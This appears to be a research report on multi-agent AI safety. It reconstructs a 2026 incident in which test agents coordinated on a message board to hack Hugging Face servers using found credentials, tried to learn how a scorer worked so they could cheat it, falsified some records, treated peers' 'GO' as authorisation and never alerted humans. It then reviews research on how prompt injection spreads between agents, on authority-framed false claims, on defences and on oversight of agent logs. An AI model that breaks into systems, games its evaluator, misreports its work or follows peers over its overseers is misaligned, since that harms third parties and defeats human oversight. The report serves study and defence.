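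The board helped spread the belief. The founder presented the strict scorer to PHASEONE[big] as an established fact, and other posts cited the paper. Neither investigation compared agents on the board with agents that only read the paper, so it's unclear how much the board added.

Agents on the board corrected some other mistakes. When sandboxes began to crash and restart, one agent blamed a lack of memory. Others reported restarts without heavy memory use, and the theory lost support. Many agents could test that claim against their own experience, but none could watch the scorer run. It ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run was over, so an agent that passed couldn't tell the others. In the spread model, the correction rate for this belief was probably close to zero.

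*Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that accounts of the motive for the attack differ. Hugging Face's analysts thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The two aims overlapped. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

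### How the attack spread

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) divides the incident into four steps: agents wrote to shared infrastructure, asked one another for help, posted working methods, and used the methods others had posted. Some of these steps were fairly minor by themselves, but together they led to a serious attack.

On the morning of July 10, an agent came across valid Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it. Participation then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

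The figure of over 90% refers to the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. Among all 1,200 agents, the share is 58% (700 agents), probably because many stopped before the attack or arrived too late for it. Neither percentage shows what a typical agent would do, because most of the agents that found the board had been looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task.

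Direct orders explain only part of the rush. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments after the attack began, but it wasn't one of the main leaders. Many agents seem to have read about the new method and joined on their own.

*The Hugging Face cascade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the pattern to a theory of revolutions in which a population seems stable until it suddenly revolts. In such a cascade, each agent joins once enough others have joined. But hundreds of agents may have read the same news at about the same time, which would also produce a sudden jump in the number joining. The joining times alone are not enough to tell which happened.

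Other agents' conduct influenced some decisions. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the experiments on copied cheating, in which agents often treated a teammate's accepted cheat as permission. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because it didn't want to harm a real company's systems. When another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more right to authorise the attack than it did.

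### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part in the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, and another announced its refusal on the board. When another agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, one vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the agent that had asked complied. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

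When an agent stopped taking part, the methods stayed on the board for the others to use. No agent is known to have alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some didn't see it as their job or saw no way to reach a person, and others treated the board as the authority to report to.

### Why did activity fall?

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including the leading coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply, but it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing the team's hubs, because many ordinary agents stopped too. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, since the attack had produced little that would help to trick the scorer. Hugging Face locked them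 out on July 13.

The board remained after its coordinators were gone. A new coordinator was active on July 13, and a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

### What did OpenAI's staff see, and when?

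OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent traffic caused an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the store, which erased the board. |
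| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents set up new boards the next day. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, after Hugging Face had disclosed an attack. |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity led staff to start shutting down the test. |
| July 20 and 21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly. |

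Staff had therefore seen agents use a message board twice before the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The leaders responsible for responding to the outage were unaware of the board or its significance. Their repairs closed the security holes they had found and removed the old messages, but the internal research model had trained while an earlier board was in use, and its agents soon built another.

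Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the breach, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had by then refined its monitoring methods with hindsight.

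### How much could the investigators establish?

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could ask only about events from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

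The investigators had about 1.2 million board entries and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its behaviour look more innocent. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding or overseeing swarms of agents.

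Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records, though the cases that the investigators found were small tests.

Missing transcripts were a bigger problem at first. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity, and they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in a project. They learned on their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set, that it was an agent that had coordinated much of the work. In that final set, they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that had probably written them. The evidence for who wrote to whom is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why agents acted as they did, which depends largely on how the AI analysts interpreted the agents' reasoning.

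## How do injected instructions spread through a team?

An injected instruction spreads when an agent that has read it passes it on, and other agents treat it as a teammate's request or an established fact. It can travel through messages, shared memory, or the context an agent gives a new subagent. In experiments, the wording of the planted text and the details of the software often mattered more than the team's basic structure.

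### How does text become an instruction?

A language model reads everything in its context as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where the user's request, the orchestrator's message and a web page begin, but the model still has to judge which parts to obey. The researcher may therefore follow the battery maker's hidden request to be named market leader as readily as the orchestrator's directions.

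Some injections contain no hidden command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The danger is that the claim of approval may be false, which a filter that looks for commands can't detect.

If the researcher passes such text on, the analyst usually sees only a colleague's request, with no sign of the original source. The analyst may also have permissions that the researcher lacks, such as access to the client's files. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with few permissions leads a program with more permissions to misuse them.

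### Do agents trust teammates more than web pages?

Injected instructions can spread when one agent asks another to carry them out. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to, even though the request was not disguised. Some of these models had resisted the same attack as a direct injection, according to *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026).

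Injected instructions spread partly because subagents are supposed to follow orders. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that they typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. But agents can also defer to equals. In the July incident, one agent took another's GO as permission to continue an attack.

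Other experiments give less reason to think that a teammate's message is especially persuasive. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through tool outputs, including retrieved documents, made an agent act outside its role in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for messages between agents and 19% for the user's input. The attacks had different targets and aims, so these rates aren't a clean comparison of how much the agents trust each source. The models were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3), and each figure is the highest among the three.

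A false claim of approval can make an agent more suspicious. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of a researcher, a validator and an executor on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The researcher read a document that falsely described the task as already approved, then passed a summary to the validator. The validator, which ran on Gemma 4, approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also blocked about half of the legitimate ones. An attacker could disrupt the team's work this way without getting any agent to obey.

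Safin and colleagues then added an agent that removed such claims before the validator read them. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%, but the validator approved 4% of the unsafe tasks in this version (three of 72 trials).

### Messages, shared memory and inherited context

An injected instruction can reach an agent that never opened the original web page in three ways:

- **Relayed messages:** An agent repeats the instruction, or a conclusion based on it, in its own output. In a chain, one agent that leaves it out can stop the spread.
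- **Shared memory:** An agent saves the instruction where others can read it. Like any blackboard entry, it can outlast its author.
- **Inherited context:** An agent creates a subagent, and the software copies some or all of the parent's context into it. The instruction arrives without any agent choosing to send it.

The attacker doesn't need access to the team's internal connections for any of these. The agents and their software do the delivery.

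### The first demonstrations

The Agent Smith attack, published in 2024, began with one agent receiving an image that hid a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Agents then passed the image to each other until it had affected over one million of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The number of affected agents grew exponentially. If each one passed the image to one new agent per round, the number would reach a million in about 20 rounds. The attack needed a specially altered image and models that could read images, so it didn't show whether ordinary text would spread the same way.

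Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that injected text could spread from one agent to another. They placed instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages that a team's first agent would read. Only some versions told each agent to pass the instructions on. The later agents had jobs such as summarising and editing, and all ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

When every agent could read the full message history, even injected instructions that didn't copy themselves often reached the end of the chain. When agents saw only part of the history, these instructions rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions still spread, but their success rate was about 20% lower than with the full history.

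GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising attacks, but it was not safer overall because it carried out the injected instructions more accurately when it missed one. GPT-3.5 often broke the attack by accident, for example by copying the text incompletely.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns where GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs and one agent was compromised at the start. The injected instruction took 4.7 turns on average to reach all 10 agents in the smallest town and about 10.7 turns to reach all 50 in the largest. Since each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so reaching 10 agents takes at least four turns and reaching 50 at least six. The spread was therefore fairly close to the maximum speed.

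This result depended on the agents' memory. They stored many memories but used only a few at a time, chosen partly by an importance score. The injected text raised its own score, and without that effect it died out after about three turns. In the spread model, the agents' forgetting gave the team a high correction rate, which the attack removed.

*NetSafe*, also from 2024, had attackers change the standing instructions of some agents and compared how misinformation, bias and harmful content then spread through networks of different shapes. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits *NetSafe* as the first work to identify spread that depends on topology, and builds its own defence on this idea.

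*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. The attack succeeded in 84% of attempts with the model MiniMax-M2.5. The study projected how it would spread among 40,000 agents if each contacted five others per cycle. One compromised agent would compromise $5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$ others, and the attack would reach nearly its maximum extent within seven or eight cycles.

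Regular cleaning wouldn't stop such an outbreak. If owners clean a share $\gamma$ of the compromised agents in each cycle, the early growth factor is

$$1 - \gamma + 4.2$$

This number stays above 1 even if every compromised agent is cleaned once per cycle, because each has already passed the attack on. However, the outbreak is a projection that assumes all agents have the same number of contacts and the attack keeps its laboratory success rate.

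### How quickly can a few agents mislead the rest?

Wang and colleagues measured the spread round by round in chains, trees, stars and random networks. They used three kinds of attack. In the first, which they call prompt injection, some agents were assigned to misinform their teammates. This is closer to placing a dishonest agent on the team than to hiding text on a web page. The second used malicious tool outputs, and the third put false statements into an agent's memory.

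The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong answers or misbehaved at the start and after three rounds of messages. The figures are averages over five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The first column covers commonsense questions.

| Structure | Misinforming agents | Malicious tool outputs | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26% to 48% | 18% to 37% | 9% to 31% |
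| Tree | 27% to 48% | 17% to 41% | 11% to 31% |
| Star | 28% to 55% | 15% to 40% | 10% to 35% |
| Random | 25% to 54% | 16% to 32% | 10% to 30% |

The measure counts any wrong answer, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of the starting shares. The more informative result is the growth, as the share roughly doubled or tripled in every structure. The star was at or near the top in all three columns.

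The choice of model made a bigger difference than the structure. In a star with misinforming agents, 41% of GPT-4o agents were wrong after three rounds, compared with 74% of DeepSeek-V3 agents. The type of question mattered too. On school mathematics, the average share of wrong agents stayed near 10% in all four structures, probably because an agent can redo a calculation itself instead of relying on another agent's answer.

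Wang and colleagues also studied larger teams in which each agent talked to every agent it was linked to. The next table shows how the share of misled agents grew when nobody intervened.

| Number of agents | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 19% | 26% |
| 35 | 0% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| 50 | 0% | 7% | 15% | 23% |
| 65 | 10% | 33% | 45% | 51% |
| 80 | 0.3% | 5% | 18% | 23% |

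The team of 65 did worst, but it also started with far more misled agents than the others, so team size alone doesn't explain these results. In most teams, fewer agents were newly misled in the third round than in the second, although many were still unaffected.

The G-Safeguard defence examines the team after each round. It turns the agents' messages into lists of numbers and combines them with a map of who wrote to whom. A neural network trained on earlier attacks then estimates which agents are compromised. The system cuts those agents' outgoing links, so teammates no longer receive their messages.

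This kept the share of misled agents in the large teams between 0% and 12% after three rounds, although Wang and colleagues had trained the network only on teams of eight. In the smaller teams, it lowered the final share, averaged over the four structures, from 51% to 30% for misinforming agents, from 38% to 25% for tool attacks, and from 32% to 17% for false memories.

In the tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of agents misled was higher with the defence than without it in all four structures. The defence also can't prevent the first infection, because it acts only after it detects suspicious messages. If it cuts off an honest agent by mistake, the team loses that agent's evidence.

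### The same claim with more authority

Wording can turn a weak attack into a strong one. Xie and colleagues inserted a single false claim, such as one about which data source to use, into teams built with six frameworks. They counted an attack as successful if the claim affected the team's final product. Each result covers 60 runs on data analysis, mathematics or general knowledge.

A plain version of the claim had success rates near zero in almost all settings. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, at 47%. The researchers then presented the same claim as an official requirement or an urgent security matter. The ranges below cover the three types of task.

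| Framework | Structure | Official requirement | Security matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | chain | 85% to 97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 98% to 100% | 77% to 97% |
| AutoGen | flat group | 95% to 100% | 98% to 100% |
| CAMEL | flat group | 100% | 98% to 100% |
| LangGraph | star | 100% | 98% to 100% |
| CrewAI | star | 32% to 52% | 33% to 47% |

The agents could often dismiss a false claim, but not when it appeared to have authority behind it. This fits Vaid's finding that an "accepted" label made agents more willing to copy a cheat. Testing only plain false claims would make most of these teams look much safer than they are.

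CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, but the official version of the claim always succeeded in LangGraph and succeeded at most about half the time in CrewAI. One possible reason is that CrewAI's manager can drop a stray claim when it combines its workers' reports, while LangGraph's supervisor adds each result to a shared state, which may preserve more of the original text. Xie and colleagues also suspect that the routing rules contribute, but they didn't test them separately.

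In the coverage test, all of CrewAI's agents adopted the outdated notice, so CrewAI does not resist false information in general. Although that test put the notice in a more trusted position and counted agents instead of final products, it shows that CrewAI's advantage depends on where the text enters.

Other studies also give no stable ranking of structures. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) reports that an attack on the messages between agents succeeded 90% of the time in a chain and 81% in a tree. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tests how teams handle harmful tasks. On web browsing, a flat group was safer than a single agent. On general computer use, the chain, the star and the flat group were all less safe than a single agent, and the chain was the least safe.

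### What does a new subagent inherit?

Many agents can now create subagents while they work. Cai and colleagues examined what these subagents receive in three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero.

OpenClaw can copy the parent's full context into a subagent. If $m(a)$ is the parent's memory and $m(b)$ is the child's, then at the moment of creation

$$m(b) = m(a)$$

The software copies everything in the parent to the child, including any injected instruction. If the child creates its own subagents in the same way, the instruction reaches them too. Unlike in the spread model, the transfer does not depend on persuasion. Whether the child acts on the instruction still depends on its language model.

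In one demonstration, Cai and colleagues gave OpenClaw's main agent a harmless rule to read out a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. They then had that agent create a subagent whose only job was to tell history jokes. The subagent followed the rule when it saw the keyword, although nobody had given it the rule directly.

Correcting the orchestrator may come too late to protect its workers. Suppose it reads the battery maker's page, creates four workers and then identifies the hidden text as an attack. It can delete the text from its own context, but the workers keep the copies they received at the start. Likewise, a new safety rule given to the orchestrator doesn't reach workers that are already running.

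OpenClaw's subagents also get most of the available tools by default, whatever their job. In another demonstration, a subagent followed an instruction in a message to shut down a sibling, without permission from their shared parent. A compromised worker could likewise shut down an agent that checks the team's work.

Hermes and Agent Zero give a subagent instructions written for its task instead of the parent agent's full context. An injection reaches the subagent only if the parent includes it in those instructions. Cai and colleagues attribute this protection to the frameworks' smaller set of features, not to deliberate security design, so later versions could lose it.

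The problems in OpenClaw also appeared with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. These demonstrations showed that an attack can work but didn't measure how often it does. Cai and colleagues propose giving each subagent only the tools and parts of memory its role requires. They also propose a shared log of withdrawn information that subagents would check before acting. They explain how these changes would block their attacks but don't measure the effect.

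Inherited context can cause errors even without an attacker. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) found that some smaller models acted on a parent's outdated conclusion even when the evidence in their context contained the right answer. If the parent first accepts 14% and later corrects it, a subagent might still use 14% even with the trade association's table in its context.

Giving subagents no history may also be risky. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how often agents carried out requests beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 30% of the time without a record of earlier legitimate requests and 7% of the time with one. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 36% and 25%. These were single agents, but a new subagent without any history may have the same difficulty recognising an unusual request. The safest option is probably to give subagents a short, checked account of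 what the user has authorised, without the web pages and messages that the parent has read.

### Can developers eliminate injection?

Probably not completely, as long as agents have to act on claims they can't verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support this with a simple argument. Suppose the battery team reads an email saying that the client has approved the manufacturer's figures. In one case the approval is real, and in another an attacker invented it. If the agents see exactly the same evidence in both cases, they must use the figures with the same probability $p$. They then fall for the attack with probability $p$ and wrongly ignore the real approval with probability $1-p$. The two error rates always add up to 1:

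$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

A more cautious team makes the first error less often and the second more often. Only better evidence, such as a digital signature or a call to the client, can reduce both. The argument therefore applies only when an attacker can find a claim that the agent can't check, and it doesn't prove that every agent is vulnerable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this situation to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

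They also tested an email assistant that the user had not authorised to send messages. An attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its emails after each failure. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails without this revision. Without further changes, the best emails succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

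The gap between 0.67% and 96.7% shows that a model can pass a fixed list of known attacks and still fail against an attacker that adapts. The experiment tested a single assistant instead of a team, and the exact rates may be out of date because all three models now have stronger successors. But even a stronger model can't verify an approval without access to the relevant records.

Detection software has a similar problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of a Meta injection detector on pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which claimed authority in one email but not in the other. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The emails contained none of the phrases typical of older attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reports that documented attacks have also become more elaborate, growing from two or three stages in 2023 to five in some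 later cases. One of the five-stage attacks moved from a coding assistant to other parts of the system.

Defences that don't depend on recognising an attack can still limit the damage. Paul and Nandy combined signed messages, checks on incoming and outgoing text, restricted tools and monitoring of unusual communication. Together these cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to a reported 4.2%, though this doesn't quite agree with their results for the four types of attack, which average about 3.2%. They used a fixed set of attack texts, so an attacker that adapts might do better.

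A signature can show that a message came from the researcher agent, but the researcher can still sign messages after following instructions injected through a web page. Safin and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker held the signing key, and found that checking signatures blocked nothing. A separate program that compared each proposed action with a fixed list of permissions blocked every unsafe action, even though the experiment had forced the validator to approve them all.

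Such a program can block harmful actions much better than false claims. In the battery team, it could stop an agent from sending the client's files to an outside address, because no task requires that. It couldn't stop the report from naming the wrong company as market leader, because the writer is allowed to name one and the program can't check whether the name is correct.

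## Where can a human overseer see that a team has gone wrong?

A human overseer often can't see the problem in a team's final answer, because a wrong report can look as polished as a right one. The evidence is more often in the log, the record of what the agents read, wrote and did. To use it, the overseer has to notice that a run has failed, find the agent and step that caused the failure, and understand what happened while there is still time to act. Most research tests how well software and language models do these jobs. The main studies with human participants each used one agent or one type of system, and none compared team structures. It is therefore unknown whether people spot failures more easily in a chain, a hierarchy or a flat group.

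### Failures without an alarm

A failed run is silent if nothing rejects the faulty message or stops the run when the fault occurs. In a fault-injection study by Zhou and colleagues, 1,722 (20.7%) of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records were silent. The share depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Silent share of the failures it caused |
|---|---|
| Only part of the evidence arrives | 76.2% |
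| The content is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives or comes too late | 0% |

Incomplete messages, which agents can mistake for whole ones, accounted for 69.6% of all silent failures.

The team's structure greatly affected how many runs failed, but hardly affected how many failed silently. The next table compares the chain, the supervisor with one worker, and the bypass workflow, which is the chain with a second route for the worker's evidence. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

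| Workflow | Runs that failed | Silent share of failures | Silent failures per 100 runs | Other failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.6% | 18.6% | 17.6 | 77.0 |
| Hierarchy | 94.7% | 18.1% | 17.1 | 77.6 |
| Bypass | 32.1% | 51.6% | 16.6 | 15.5 |

The second route prevented about four fifths of the failures that raised an alarm but hardly any of the silent ones. Wrong or incomplete content caused 94.8% of the silent failures that remained.

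An overseer who responds only to alarms would therefore catch 81% of failures in the chain but only 48% in the bypass workflow. This makes the bypass look harder to oversee, but the overseer misses about the same number of failures in both. A run without an alarm is also much more trustworthy in the bypass workflow. If successful runs raise no alarms, the chance that a quiet run has failed is

$$\frac{17.6}{17.6 + 5.4} \approx 77\%$$

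in the chain and

$$\frac{16.6}{16.6 + 67.9} \approx 20\%$$

in the bypass workflow. Both figures apply only to runs with an inserted fault. In normal use most runs have no such fault, so a quiet run would be right far more often.

The silent share also depends on which faults the researchers chose to insert. It reflects what the software recorded, not what a person would have noticed, and it includes runs that had the right answer but lacked the required evidence.

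Successful runs can hide errors too. In a follow-up test, the bypass workflow succeeded in every run with a fault, but an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of those runs. An overseer who checked only the results would have had no reason to repair the faulty connection.

### Do people notice what the alarms miss?

People often miss silent failures. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

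*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check a web agent called Magentic-UI. The agent shows its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people could correct the agent as it worked. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes.

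In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the log recorded only what the agent reported, the participant would have had to check the cart to see the error.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface that states both the requirements and the assumptions the agent made. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old interface. With 12 participants, these effect sizes are uncertain.

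Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. An error cascade can also look reasonable, because the analyst's forecast follows correctly from the researcher's 14% growth rate. An overseer who checks whether each step follows from the last will find nothing wrong until they open the trade association's table. Disagreement between agents can point the overseer to the error, but only if more than one agent looked up the growth rate.

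### Which agent caused the failure, and when?

Failure attribution means finding what caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of it, Who&When. The test contains logs of 184 failed runs: 58 from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs four specialists, and 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task.

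The test asks for the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The action is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\bigl(\tau^{(i,t)}\bigr) = 0$$

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error. In the battery team, this is the researcher's misreading of the table, because correcting it would have corrected the report.

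Three human experts took 84 hours in total to label the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and had to settle those cases with the others. For some runs, they had to visit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy at naming the step.

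These averages include tests in which GPT-4o had the correct answer to the team's task, which an overseer usually doesn't have. Without the answer, all three methods found the step in the short CaptainAgent runs less often than random guessing would, 14% to 17% of the time compared with 19%.

When each method's diagnoses were combined across all the Magentic-One failures, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could therefore use many unreliable diagnoses to decide which agent to improve, but an overseer couldn't rely on one to decide what to do about a single run.

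Accuracy is low partly because models tend to blame a visible slip, such as an incomplete search, even if another agent later repaired it. To address this, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps depended on which others, then estimate how correcting each suspected step would have changed the outcome. This improved accuracy at identifying the step at fault by up to 8.27% over earlier methods on Who&When. However, the method uses the correct answer to the task, so it is better suited to testing a team than to overseeing one at work.

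The labels are also open to doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed because a content filter blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels attribute 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. A method could therefore score well by attributing a failure to the web-browsing agent when the program had generated the answer.

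Tests also differ in how they define responsibility. Suppose the reviewer in the battery team is assigned to check figures and has the table, but still approves 14%. Under the definition in Who&When, the researcher caused the failure. Under the definition in TraceElephant, a newer test, the reviewer did, because the team could still have recovered until the reviewer missed the mistake. The two answers are useful for different repairs, and scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable.

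### What the log leaves out

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes it impossible to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21% of Who&When cases. Their own test, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step, the agents' instructions and a copy of the system that researchers can rerun. It includes runs from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single programming agent, but they count its functions as separate components.

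Chen and colleagues measured what the extra information adds by having a model search the logs with different parts removed. In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task.

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, instructions and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |
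| All of these, and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Full logs raised the model's accuracy at identifying the step where the team went wrong, but only from 17% to 30%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step helped a little more. Without the correct answer to the task, the best accuracy was 61% for identifying the agent at fault and 28% for the step.

The inputs help because they show whether an analyst that used 14% ever received the table, which the outputs alone can't reveal.

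In Magentic-One, models found 8% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third, and 52% of those in the last third. Most of the system's decisive errors came early, when they were hardest to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor first plan often does no visible harm until several attempts have failed. In CaptainAgent, the models were about equally accurate throughout the run. This difference might mean that early errors are especially hard to trace under an orchestrator, but the comparison includes only one system of each kind, so it might also reflect how Magentic-One repeatedly revises its plans.

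In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs don't always contain enough evidence for the claims people base on them. They distinguish records of a whole run, of single calls to a model or tool, and of communication between agents. A log could list every model call in detail and still not show which agent passed the 14% to which. In the July 2026 incident, for example, the investigators mistook the main coordinator for a project phase until they had nearly all the transcripts.

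### Does each structure have its own typical failure?

An overseer who knows how a team usually fails can start by looking in the most likely place. Liu and colleagues compared 851 runs that earlier researchers had sorted into 14 types of failure, and added runs with inserted faults. The types of failure that were unusually common varied with the team's structure.

| Structure | Typical failure | What it could look like in the battery team |
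|---|---|---|
| Chain | Lost information | The researcher notes that the table covers only Europe, but the note never reaches the writer |
| Hierarchy | Missing or faulty verification | The orchestrator approves the report without opening the table |
| Flat group | Confused roles | Two agents both rewrite the forecast, and each assumes that the other has checked the growth rate |
| Blackboard | Drifting meaning | One agent enters growth in revenue, and a later agent reads it as growth in units sold |

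In one blackboard run, a team was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The last two messages are consistent with each other, so an overseer would notice the problem only by comparing them with the earlier request.

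The evidence for these patterns is weaker than it looks, because each structure in the 851 runs comes from a single framework. ChatDev provides all the chains, Magentic-One all the hierarchies, and MetaGPT all the blackboards. A pattern that seems to belong to blackboards may therefore come from MetaGPT's instructions or the tasks it received. Huang and colleagues counted MetaGPT as a chain, which makes its failures even harder to assign to one structure. The 851 runs include no flat groups, so the pattern for those comes only from the supplementary runs.

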